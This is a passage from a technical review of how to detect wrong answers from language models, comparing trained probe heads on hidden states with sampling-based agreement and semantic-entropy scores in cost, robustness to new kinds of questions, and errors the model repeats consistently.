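If one answer costs $0.001 and sampling takes ten extra answers, sampling adds $0.01 per question. A head that costs $25 then pays for itself after 2,500 questions. Adding 1,000 hand-graded labels at an assumed $1 each raises the head's cost to $1,025, and it breaks even after 102,500 questions. With machine grading at 3 cents per answer instead, the head costs $55 and breaks even after 5,500 questions.

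Counting the compute needed to run the head barely changes these results. If the head adds 4.9% to the compute for each answer, the first figure rises from 2,500 to 2,512.

The assumed $0.001 is plausible for someone running an open model, but the cost depends heavily on how busy the hardware is. At the hourly rate that Gnosis implies, a 12.79-second response costs $0.0037 on a processor serving one request at a time. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 1,319 GSM8K test questions in at most 24 hours on one processor, or less than 0.7 seconds and about $0.0002 per answer. These figures are rough because the processors differ in price, but they suggest that the $1,025 head would break even after anywhere from about 28,000 to more than 500,000 questions.

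Preparing 2,000 training questions with entropy labels takes 22,000 answers, as many as sampling would draw to score 2,200 new questions. Apart from the cost of training the probe and grouping the answers, the head therefore breaks even after 2,200 questions, whatever an answer costs. *OpenHalDet* loses this advantage because it trains its semantic entropy probe on answers marked correct or hallucinated, which requires the grading that entropy labels avoid.

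More efficient sampling methods raise the break-even point. If the Bayesian estimator by Ciosek and colleagues needs only 5.9 samples to match the results of ten, the $25 head needs about 4,200 questions to pay for itself. A cascade that draws samples only when the head's score is inconclusive also lowers the average *m*.

The formula assumes that both scores are equally good, but a small difference in quality can outweigh the saving. Suppose sampling catches one more wrong answer per 1,000 questions than the head does, and each missed one costs $20. The extra catches are worth $0.02 per question, twice what sampling costs.

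### Retraining

A new model has different hidden states and gives different answers, so the builder must generate new training answers, grade them and train the head again. Repeating the full $1,025 preparation four times a year costs $4,100. The head then saves money only if the system answers more than 410,000 questions a year, or about 1,100 a day. With machine grading, four rounds cost $220 and the head saves money above 22,000 questions a year. The training questions and their reference answers can be reused, so a builder who expects frequent model changes should put more effort into good reference answers and less into grading individual answers.

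Even running the same model at a different numeric precision can require a new head. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), each probe works with only one model, one layer and one precision. Aiersilan's results show that probes can work well on models compressed to 4 bits, but those probes were trained on the compressed models, so the results don't show that a probe trained at 16 bits would still work after the model is compressed.

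Sampling needs much less maintenance than a self-evaluation head. The same code works with a new model, although the threshold may need changing because its sampled answers may agree with each other more or less often.

### Samples that the system already has

If a system already draws several answers for a majority vote, the agreement score needs no extra answers (*m* = 0), so replacing it with a self-evaluation head saves no sampling. The head would be worth adding only if it ranked answers better than the vote share does. For mathematics problems with short final answers, computing the vote share only requires comparing strings. Semantic entropy also requires entailment checks, but no new answers.

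If the system already draws four answers for voting and the score needs ten, only the other six add to the cost. The $1,025 head then breaks even after about 171,000 questions instead of 102,500.

### Long reasoning traces

With reasoning models, a head pays for itself much sooner. At $12 per million output tokens, a trace of 10,000 tokens costs $0.12, so ten extra traces cost $1.20. The $25 head then pays for itself after 21 questions and the $1,025 head after 855. Four full retrainings a year would pay for themselves at about 3,400 questions a year.

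Ten samples may be more than a reasoning model needs. In experiments by Del and colleagues, the average of agreement and stated confidence over two samples usually beat either signal alone over eight samples. If one of the two samples is the answer shown to the user, only one is extra, and the $1,025 head breaks even after about 8,500 questions. Comparing a head with ten-sample voting on a reasoning model therefore exaggerates how much money the head saves.

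### Ten samples at commercial prices

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues calculated the cost of self-consistency for two closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at May 2026 prices. They compared ten-sample voting with their own system, which draws four chains of reasoning and adds other signals. The table gives the cost per question. MedQA is a set of medical licensing questions.

| Questions and model | Ten-sample self-consistency | Four-sample system |
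|---|---|---|
| MedQA: Gemini | $0.0202 | $0.0111 |
| MedQA: Claude | $0.0607 | $0.0294 |
| GPQA Diamond: Gemini | $0.0330 | $0.0162 |
| GPQA Diamond: Claude | $0.0914 | $0.0416 |
| MMLU-Pro: Gemini | $0.0173 | $0.0099 |
| MMLU-Pro: Claude | $0.0613 | $0.0296 |

The average cost per question is about $0.047 for ten samples and $0.023 for the four-sample system, a saving of about half. The paper's figures give the same proportional saving, but the costs it reports as "per question", $0.2839 and $0.1379, are the sums of the two columns.

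These samples were also short. Even if the whole charge were for output, the most expensive ones would have only about 550 tokens each. Longer reasoning traces would cost much more.

Besides generating four reasoning chains, the four-sample system uses a second model to propose candidate answers, a third to judge them, and an embedding model to measure how close the reasoning comes to each candidate. The original model also states its confidence. Generating the four chains accounts for 70% to 88% of the total cost. The system's median AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.71 for self-consistency over eight samples. The cost comparison used ten samples for self-consistency, but scaling those prices down to eight still leaves the system 28% to 43% cheaper.

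However, this advantage may not be available on new questions, because the judge checks whether the proposed candidates include the reference answer, which a live system doesn't have. Combining the signals also requires fitting several logistic regressions to graded answers, and the resource comparison leaves out this step.

Plain four-sample voting avoids both problems and costs 40% as much as ten samples, or $0.007 to $0.037 per question. On GPQA Diamond, it reached an AUROC of 0.690 with Gemini and 0.747 with Claude. A simpler version of the paper's method, which uses the listed answer options and doesn't need the judge, reached 0.701 with Gemini and 0.727 with Claude from four samples. Plain voting is a sensible first choice for multiple-choice questions like these.

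### Closed models

Customers of closed models usually can't get the models' hidden states, but they can still train a cross-model probe. *Grounding Probes* tests one that uses the hidden states of an open observer model to estimate whether supplied documents support an answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.894 with all answers pooled and 0.859 when averaged across task types.

This adds the cost of running the observer, but the observer doesn't generate any text. At the average API price of $0.047 for ten samples, a probe that costs $1,025 to prepare would break even after about 22,000 questions, not counting the observer. The observer's hidden states don't depend on which model wrote the text, so a new closed model doesn't automatically require a new probe.

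The probe may need a new threshold when the model changes. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.763 overall but only about 0.40 for the two models that hallucinated in roughly 10% of their answers. Rare errors lower F1 even when the probe ranks answers equally well, so the lower score doesn't prove that the probe stopped working. But a customer who switches to a more accurate model should grade a fresh sample of its answers before reusing the old threshold.

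## How well the scores hold up on new kinds of questions

A self-evaluation head saves money only if it works on the questions people ask, which often differ from those in its training set. This difference, called distribution shift, can make the head's scores much less reliable because the head may have learned which topics or formats were hard in training rather than how to recognize a wrong answer.

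Suppose a training set has 100 questions about capital cities, of which the model gets 90 right, and 100 about drug targets, of which it gets 30 right. A head that recognizes only the topic could give every answer about a capital 0.9 and every answer about a drug 0.3. These scores would be perfectly calibrated. Across the 9,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer would score higher in 6,300 and tie in 3,000, so the AUROC would be 0.81. But on drug questions alone, the AUROC would be 0.5. On a third topic, the score would depend on which training topic the new hidden states resembled.

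A score based on agreement among samples has no trained weights of its own, so it can't learn such a pattern. If the model's sampled answers to a question on an unfamiliar topic differ, the score falls even if nobody has labelled answers on that topic.

A change of format can still distort a sampling score. If a model guesses at a yes-or-no question and its ten answers split evenly, the semantic entropy is 0.693. If its ten answers to an open question fall into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 0.898, so the guess looks more certain. Self-consistency is 0.5 for the guess and 0.6 for the open question, which is a more sensible order. A threshold on entropy therefore needs checking whenever the format changes.

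### Testing on a task left out of training

Researchers can measure how reliable the head's scores are on new kinds of questions by training the head on all but one of several question sets, then testing it on the set left out. Repeating this for every set shows which kinds of questions make the scores less reliable.

A fall in a head's AUROC on a new kind of question is hard to interpret without testing two other scores on the same questions, one from a head trained on that kind of question and one that involves no training. *The First Token Knows* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) tested an untrained score based on the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer. Its AUROC averaged 0.875 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 0.764 on TriviaQA. If a trained head's AUROC also fell by 0.11 between these sets, the reason might be that the TriviaQA answers are harder to rank.

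The easiest mistake is to use the left-out questions to choose the layer. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on medical questions in textbook prose and tested them on other styles of writing. The average loss in AUROC was 0.095 when they picked the best layer for each style by its test result, and 0.160 when they picked the layer using only textbook questions. The second figure is the relevant one for someone who doesn't know what users will write.

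Picking the best layer also inflates the score of a probe that has learned nothing. When Mishra and colleagues trained probes on shuffled labels, the average AUROC over all layers was 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The best layers averaged 0.557, and one reached 0.622.

Another mistake is to test on reworded facts from the training set. Mishra and colleagues included facts from the training set in an earlier version of their test, and the average loss appeared to be only 0.053.

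Pooling several test sets before computing the AUROC lets a head score well just by telling easy sets from hard ones. Computing the AUROC within each set and then averaging is safer. The left-out set must also differ enough from the training data. TriviaQA is only a mild test for a head trained on Natural Questions, since both consist of short factual questions.

### The 2024 comparison with embedding regression

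Farquhar and colleagues made the best-known comparison between sampling and a trained head on new kinds of questions. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five question sets, for 30 pairings of model and task. The sets covered trivia, search queries, general knowledge, biomedicine and arithmetic word problems. Their trained baseline, embedding regression, was a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state.

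Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 pairings, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for embedding regression. Farquhar and colleagues report that embedding regression performed well on questions like those in its training set but failed on questions from a different distribution.

The averages don't show how much of the 0.103 gap came from the change of questions. The regression was a simple head on models that are now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence of how a stronger head would do today. The entropy-trained probes of Kossen and colleagues also did worse than ten-sample semantic entropy on new question sets.

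### Probe directions for different tasks

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states: the further a state lies along it, the higher the score. If one direction separated right from wrong answers on every task, a probe trained on trivia would also work on mathematics. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, tested this by training a separate probe for each of seven tasks and comparing the weights by cosine similarity:

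$$\cos(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two probes is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the main experiment, with Qwen2.5-7B, the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. Transfer followed a similar pattern. Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA, which all test recall of facts, worked on the other two sets, but probes mostly failed to transfer between these sets and biology or mathematics.

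"Orthogonal" is a strong word for a cosine similarity below 0.5, which allows any angle wider than 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have an absolute similarity of about 0.02. Different weights can also produce identical scores. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, a probe that uses only the first will agree on every answer with a probe that uses only the second, even though their weights have a cosine similarity of 0.

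The same objection applies to a second comparison, in which Azizian and colleagues trained probes with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Most pairs of these sparse probes shared less than 15% of the dimensions they used, while the probes trained on TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%. Across all pairs of ordinary probes, the correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59. Similarity therefore accounts for only about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred, and the failed transfers are better evidence than the similarity between probes.

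Training on a mixture of other tasks didn't solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues trained on six tasks and tested on the seventh. Whichever task they held out, AUROC was substantially lower than with a probe trained for that task. Even the best weighted sum of the other six tasks' probes, found using marked answers from the seventh, fell short. A more flexible head, with 16 small networks and a layer that chooses among them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. Training on all seven tasks came close to matching the task-specific probes. These results are a reason to collect some labelled questions of every kind the system will face.

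Azizian and colleagues also tested thresholds on unseen tasks, aiming to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A cautious method of setting the threshold lowered the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of right answers, compared with 52% for the ordinary probes.

### Changing one thing at a time in medical questions

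A new question set usually differs from the old one in topic, style and difficulty at once. Mishra and colleagues (September 2026) tried to separate these changes. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing examination, and paired each question once with its right answer and once with a wrong option. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then rewrote every pair in four styles, which produced 4,000 texts. The styles were textbook prose, a patient's plain language, the shorthand of a clinical note, and colloquial internet English.

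Mishra and colleagues asked each of four open models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, whether a given answer to a question was medically correct. A logistic probe read the hidden state at the end of this prompt. They trained the probes on 400 questions in textbook prose and used the other 100 for the register test. For the specialty test, they trained on seven medical specialties and tested on eight others, over five random splits. For the corpus test, they applied the MedQA probe to two other exam collections without retraining it. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models.

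| Change | Familiar questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's language | 0.775 | 0.728 |
| Colloquial English | 0.775 | 0.696 |
| Clinical notes | 0.775 | 0.631 |
| New specialties | 0.784 | 0.753 |
| MMLU medical subjects | 0.772 | 0.653 |
| MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.776 | 0.561 |

Testing on a new specialty hardly affected the probes' performance, which is evidence that they hadn't mainly memorized topics. On MedMCQA, however, the probe performed close to chance. To test whether the terse questions were the cause, Mishra and colleagues had Claude rewrite 100 of them as patient stories like those in MedQA, without changing the answers. The AUROC on the rewritten questions was still only 0.559, so the form of the question wasn't the problem. They suspect the cause is how the exam writers wrote the wrong options.

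Answer length is another possible explanation, which they don't rule out. Claude tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, and a classifier that only counted words reached AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts, but 0.52 on the original MedMCQA answers. A probe trained on Claude's rewriting could therefore have relied partly on length and lost that cue on MedMCQA. When Claude rewrote the MedMCQA answers as well as the questions, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.727. A probe trained and tested on MedQA's original answer options reached only 0.653.

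The MedMCQA items in the main test kept their original wording, so the test changed both the exam and the author of the answers. Some of the 0.21 loss probably comes from the rewriting, although Mishra and colleagues argue that length doesn't affect their comparisons because they built all the inputs in the same way.

Their test on 84 questions that real patients had posted on Reddit avoids this flaw. Each wrong claim was a small edit of a right one, and word count did not help tell them apart (0.51). The probe reached 0.695 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.680 with Llama-3-8B, but only 0.606 and 0.542 with the two smaller Gemma models. So the probe had learned something besides length that carried over to ordinary writing, at least in the larger models.

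### The medical probes against untrained scores

Mishra and colleagues compared the probe with three scores that need no training: P(True), agreement between the model's low-temperature output and three samples, and the average entropy of the token probabilities. They report that the probe beat three-sample agreement by 6 to 11 AUROC points and token entropy by 13 to 31. P(True) scored 4 to 5 points below the probe on the Gemma models and about the same as the probe on the other two models.

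However, for the three unfamiliar registers, these figures include facts from the probe's training set. The table below adds the probe's results on unseen facts. All values are averages over the four models.

| Register | Probe, unseen facts | Probe, as compared | P(True) | Three-sample agreement | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.775 | 0.780 | 0.761 | 0.671 | 0.584 |
| Patient | 0.728 | 0.755 | 0.703 | 0.635 | 0.501 |
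| Clinical note | 0.631 | 0.704 | 0.722 | 0.667 | 0.541 |
| Colloquial | 0.696 | 0.723 | 0.676 | 0.631 | 0.470 |

On clinical notes, the probe scores 0.631, well below P(True) and slightly below agreement, which did almost as well there as on textbook prose. The columns may not cover exactly the same facts, so small differences mean little. But the probe's advantage clearly shrinks when the test excludes facts the probe was trained on.

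The comparison is also unfair to agreement and token entropy. The model seems to be judging a supplied answer with a yes or no. If it firmly rejects a wrong answer, all three samples are "No", agreement is perfect, and the wrong answer gets the highest possible score. P(True) avoids this because it uses the probability of "Yes". Using only three samples also produces many ties. Mishra and colleagues didn't report the untrained scores on MedMCQA or MMLU, where the probe did worst, so their results don't show whether sampling would have held up better.

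The scale of the scores changed with the kind of text, even where the scores still ranked answers well. For Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patient language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial English. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.341. Refitting the scores with some answers marked right or wrong lowered it to 0.135, which is still poor. A probe moved to a new kind of text will probably need a new threshold.

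### Scores that need neither samples nor labels

If training causes the trouble and sampling costs too much, a score that needs neither would be attractive. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, propose one that measures how widely the model spreads its attention. For each token and each attention unit, with attention weights *aⱼ* on the tokens it can draw on, they compute

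$$s = 1-\sum_j a_j^2$$

If a unit puts 0.97 of its attention on one token and 0.01 on each of three others, *s* is 0.06. If it spreads its attention evenly over the four, *s* is 0.75. The method averages *s* over tokens and units and treats a higher average as a sign of error. The reasoning is that further training would change a widely spread pattern more easily, so such a pattern may mean the answer depends on something the model hasn't learned well.

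Ostmeier and colleagues tested an untrained score on five question sets, using five models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The score had an average AUROC of 0.736, compared with 0.655 for verbalized confidence and 0.646 for token entropy. Results ranged from 0.632 on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, to 0.879 on competition mathematics.

A probe trained with labels on the same attention measurements reached 0.867 on familiar questions, much better than the plain average. On a new question set, it was only 0.001 better.

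Their comparison with hidden-state probes is harder to use because the figures conflict. They give 0.739 for a hidden-state probe on new question sets, about the same as the untrained score, but they also report that such probes fall by 0.299 from 0.868, which would leave 0.569. Averaging over different question sets can't plausibly explain the difference, since the probe would need to score about 0.98 on FEVER and mathematics for the average to reach 0.739.

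The high result in mathematics also needs to be checked for an effect of answer length. Attention spread evenly over 100 tokens gives *s* = 0.99, so the score can rise simply because a text is longer. The test sets included answers cut off at the length limit, which are long and usually wrong.

Gabriel and Wang tested first-token confidence, a simpler score that needs only token probabilities. It takes the 100 most likely candidates for the answer's first token, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, computes the entropy *H*, and returns 1 − *H*/ln 100. On PopQA and TriviaQA with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, its average AUROC was 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among ten sampled answers. The difference was statistically significant in three of six cases, so it is safer to treat the two methods as tied.

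Neither score can overfit to a training set. But Gabriel and Wang tested only short factual answers, where the first token often determines which name the model will give. Their score has no obvious counterpart for a proof or a long explanation. Ostmeier and colleagues covered more kinds of question but didn't test a sampling score on them.

### Training on many question sets

Training on a wider range of questions should make it harder for a head to rely on the quirks of one dataset. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on a single task failed on others, while training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. The P(IK) head also did better on GSM8K after training on four tasks than after training on trivia alone.

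This is compatible with the failures that Azizian and colleagues found. They compared a mixed probe with one trained for the target task, while the other two results compare a mixed probe with one trained on a single different task. A mixed probe can beat one trained on a different task and still do much worse than one trained for the target task. Azizian and colleagues also had only six training tasks, and when biology was held out, none of the six was about biology.

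Training a probe on more varied text doesn't automatically help. Mishra and colleagues trained one on an equal mix of all four registers, and its average AUROC across them was 0.729, compared with 0.728 for a probe trained on patient language alone and 0.709 for one trained on textbook prose. On clinical notes, the mixed probe did better than the textbook probe, at 0.663 compared with 0.631.

### When a direction carries over

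Some of the disagreement about transfer comes from the choice of model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain factual statements and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and report that such probes also transfer to question answering. However, they set a low standard for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5.

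Transfer also depends on the layer a probe is trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. The same kind of probe transferred well in the middle layers, so testing only layer 8 would have wrongly suggested that transfer was impossible.

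Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder to check. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities lie in a country had an AUROC of 0.57 on claims about five cities, while a probe trained on five-city claims reached 0.82. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain part of the drop.

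The wording of the prompt also changed the probe directions. Adding a question such as "Is the following correct?" before a factual statement produced a direction almost perpendicular to the one learned without it. The added question also improved transfer in some cases. For example, probes trained on one-step arithmetic went from 0.96 to 1.0 on simple factual statements. A head should therefore be trained with the same prompt template it will be used with.

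### What can be compared across the studies

The AUROCs in these studies come from different tasks. Azizian and colleagues scored answers the model wrote itself. Mishra and colleagues scored exam answers, half of them wrong by design, and Poulis and colleagues scored ready-made statements. Exam authors write wrong options to tempt students, and the model may represent these quite differently from its own mistakes. A probe's AUROC of 0.56 on MedMCQA therefore can't be compared with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy.

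| Study | What the probe scores | What changes | Sampling tested after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | The model's own answers | Question set | Yes, ten samples |
| Kossen and colleagues | The model's own answers | Question set | Yes, ten samples |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Task | No |
| Ostmeier and colleagues | The model's own answers | Question set | No |
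| Mishra and colleagues | Supplied answers | Register, specialty, exam | Three samples, registers only |
| Poulis and colleagues | Supplied statements | Difficulty, layer, prompt | No |

It is safer to compare drops in score within one study than scores across studies, provided the researchers chose the layer the same way each time. Gnosis's success with larger models from the same family doesn't belong in either comparison, because the model changed while the kinds of question stayed the same.

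The later studies all show that a probe can lose much of its value on a new task, but they don't show that agreement between samples would have kept its value there. Direct evidence for that comes from the two 2024 comparisons, which used ten samples on short answers and full sentences. None of these studies compared agreement with a trained head on unfamiliar questions when each sample is a long chain of reasoning.

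## Errors the model repeats every time

Even on familiar topics, agreement among samples fails to reveal an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). For example, if all ten samples wrongly name KRAS G12D as sotorasib's target, the answer gets the same self-consistency and semantic entropy scores as a correct answer given in all ten samples.

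Drawing more samples rarely helps detect these errors. If the right answer has a probability of 2%, it has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in ten samples and an 87% chance in a hundred. But one different answer in a hundred gives an entropy of only 0.056 nats, so the model still looks nearly certain of its wrong answer.

Unanimous answers to mathematics problems are usually right. Yu and colleagues found 7,485 responses for which all eight samples agreed, and only 243 (3.2%) were wrong. Agreement can be much less reliable on hard science questions. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA Diamond when agreement was above 0.8. However, Ding's data came from runs by students on a graduate course, who didn't record the exact model version.

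### Separating repeated errors from varying ones

For each wrong greedy answer, Tan and colleagues drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the greedy answer, and as inconsistent otherwise. They treated two answers as having the same meaning if each entailed the other.

Tan and colleagues then built two datasets for each model and question set. The wrong answers in one were all repeated errors, while those in the other all varied between samples. Both datasets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones. They trained a separate probe on each dataset, using a small network that read the hidden state of the last token.

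The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, and average AUROCs across eight cases (four models, each on SciQ and TriviaQA).

| Score | Llama on SciQ: varying errors | Llama on SciQ: repeated errors | Average: varying errors | Average: repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.819 | 0.633 | 0.754 | 0.563 |
| P(True) | 0.763 | 0.625 | 0.788 | 0.664 |
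| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.908 | 0.729 | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.909 | 0.807 |

The sharp drop in semantic entropy's AUROC follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. If every repeated error has an entropy of 0, a right answer can have the same entropy but never a lower one. When a share *f* of the right answers also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is *f*/2, so a share of 92% would give 0.46. The other scores also did worse, which is more informative. Even the probe's AUROC fell by 0.13 on SciQ, so Llama's hidden states separate repeated errors from right answers less clearly than they separate varying errors.

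The probe results may also be too favourable. A probe whose only wrong training examples are repeated errors can learn whatever distinguishes those errors from correct answers. In practice, developers train one head on a mixture of repeated and varying errors. If most of the errors vary, the head can do well by detecting signs of uncertainty and still give repeated errors high scores. The probe trained on the other question set has the same advantage, because it also learned only from repeated errors. Tan and colleagues don't report results for a probe trained on both kinds of error, or for one trained on varying errors and tested on repeated ones.

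Yu and colleagues provide some evidence on mixed training. Their logistic regression relies on asking for the final answer a second time. They trained it on accuracy labels for all kinds of answers and tested it on answers with high agreement. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Votes for the most common answer | Responses | Wrong | Self-consistency | Trained regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 8 | 9,744 | 924 | 0.806 | 0.895 |
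| At least 6 of 8 | 9,036 | 574 | 0.729 | 0.876 |
| At least 7 of 8 | 8,173 | 334 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| 8 of 8 | 7,485 | 243 | 0.500 | 0.839 |

A score trained on mixed errors can still rank answers well when all the sampled answers agree. But the regression doesn't use hidden states, and all the problems were in math, so a probe on short factual answers may behave differently.

### An average that hides the failure

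Most evaluations mix the two kinds of error. If 30% of the wrong answers are repeated errors, the overall AUROC of semantic entropy for Llama on SciQ would be about

$$0.7 \times 0.882 + 0.3 \times 0.461 = 0.756$$

This looks like a moderately good score, but the method does worse than chance on nearly a third of the errors. If the model repeated half of its errors every time, the AUROC would fall to 0.67.

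Suppose a model gives 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones, of which 90 are repeated errors. If 92% of the right answers never vary, accepting only answers with an entropy of 0 keeps 644 right answers and all 90 repeated errors. The error rate is then 12%, and the threshold can't be made stricter because entropy is never negative. Anyone who tests a score should therefore sample the test questions once, sort the errors as Tan and colleagues did, and report an AUROC for each kind of error.

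### Larger models and reasoning models

Tan and colleagues counted varying and repeated errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more, so repeated errors made up a larger share of the total. For example, if a small model makes 30 varying and 10 repeated errors per hundred questions, and a large one makes 10 of each, the share of repeated errors rises from a quarter to a half.

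Wrong reference answers could explain part of this trend. If a reference is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer is counted as repeating an error, and this happens more often with better models. Tan and colleagues checked 300 gradings by hand and disagreed with only one, but checking whether answers match their references can miss mistakes in the references.

Althoubi studied the effect of reasoning without changing the model. Qwen3 can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, using the same weights, so he compared the two modes at 8 and 32 billion parameters on five question sets. With eight samples per question, he measured the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

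$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of wrong answers to the question and *nₐ* is the number of those that give answer *a*. If six of the eight samples are wrong, and four of them give the same answer while the other two each give a different one, *C* is 12/30, or 0.4.

Reasoning raised the average in all ten comparisons. On MATH-500, the average rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger one. Because reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that the model had answered wrongly at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it. Nine comparisons had enough of these problems, and reasoning raised the average in all nine.

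But reasoning also made errors less common. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The mistakes a reasoning model does make are more alike, however, so agreement is less likely to reveal them. In both Qwen3 models, agreement had a slightly lower AUROC with reasoning on. For the smaller model, it fell from 0.869 to 0.805 on the four question sets other than MATH-500.

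### What each label teaches the head

Accuracy and expected-accuracy labels both mark a repeated error as wrong, so a head trained on either can learn to catch such errors if the model's hidden states distinguish them from right answers. Tan and colleagues' probe results show that the hidden states do this to some extent.

Entropy labels are misleading for errors the model repeats every time. In the example with 1,000 answers, the 90 repeated errors get the label "low", like the 644 right answers that never vary. Training then penalizes the head for flagging these errors. The loss is 1.61 if the head gives a repeated error an 80% probability of high entropy, but only 0.11 if it gives 10%. The better the head learns its labels, the more closely it matches the sampling score, which misses these errors.

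This argument is based on how training works, and two things could weaken it. First, a head never learns its labels perfectly. If the hidden states for repeated errors resemble those for varying ones, an entropy-trained head may give both a high probability of disagreement, despite its labels. Second, the sampling temperature matters. Suppose a single-token wrong answer has a probability of 0.9 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability rises to 0.988 and 15 samples all agree 83% of the time, so Tan and colleagues would usually classify the error as repeated. But Kossen and colleagues drew their ten training samples at a temperature of 1, where all ten agree only 35% of the time. The label could still be "low", though, because one different answer gives an entropy of only 0.325.

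A direct test would be to train one head on accuracy labels and another on entropy labels, then compare them only on repeated errors. No published study appears to have done this. Kossen and colleagues didn't separate the two kinds of error, and *OpenHalDet* can't settle the question because its "semantic entropy probe" is trained on accuracy labels.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) provides indirect evidence from TruthfulQA, where models often confidently state common misconceptions. Semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of 0.58, while the paper's probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. The average entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones, a difference too small for reliable detection. A head that predicted this entropy perfectly would also score 0.58.

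Entropy labels do better than accuracy labels on new question sets, but a head can have the higher overall AUROC and still miss repeated errors. Suppose an entropy-trained head has an AUROC of 0.80 on varying errors and 0.50 on repeated ones, while an accuracy-trained head has 0.70 and 0.65. The entropy-trained head does better overall as long as repeated errors make up less than 40% of errors. Someone who uses entropy labels because reference answers are scarce should therefore use some of the available ones to check answers that the head scores as safe.

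Accuracy labels can also miss errors if another model assigns them without a reference answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) treated one model's answers as the truth and graded other models against them. A wrong answer then counted as right whenever both models made the same mistake, which inflated the measured accuracy of models weaker than the grader.

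*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar bias when graders judged free-text answers from their own knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). A head trained on such grades would learn to accept mistakes that the grader also makes.

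### The cross-model probe

If two models make different mistakes, the second model's hidden states may reveal an error that the first model repeats. Tan and colleagues therefore give the question and the first model's answer to a second model, which they call the verifier. One probe reads the hidden states of the original model and another reads those of the verifier. Both output the probability that the answer is wrong, and the final score is a weighted average:

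$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{verifier}}$$

If the model's own probe gives 0.2, the verifier's probe gives 0.8, and λ is 0.5, the answer gets an error score of 0.5. Tan and colleagues chose λ by trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 on validation questions.

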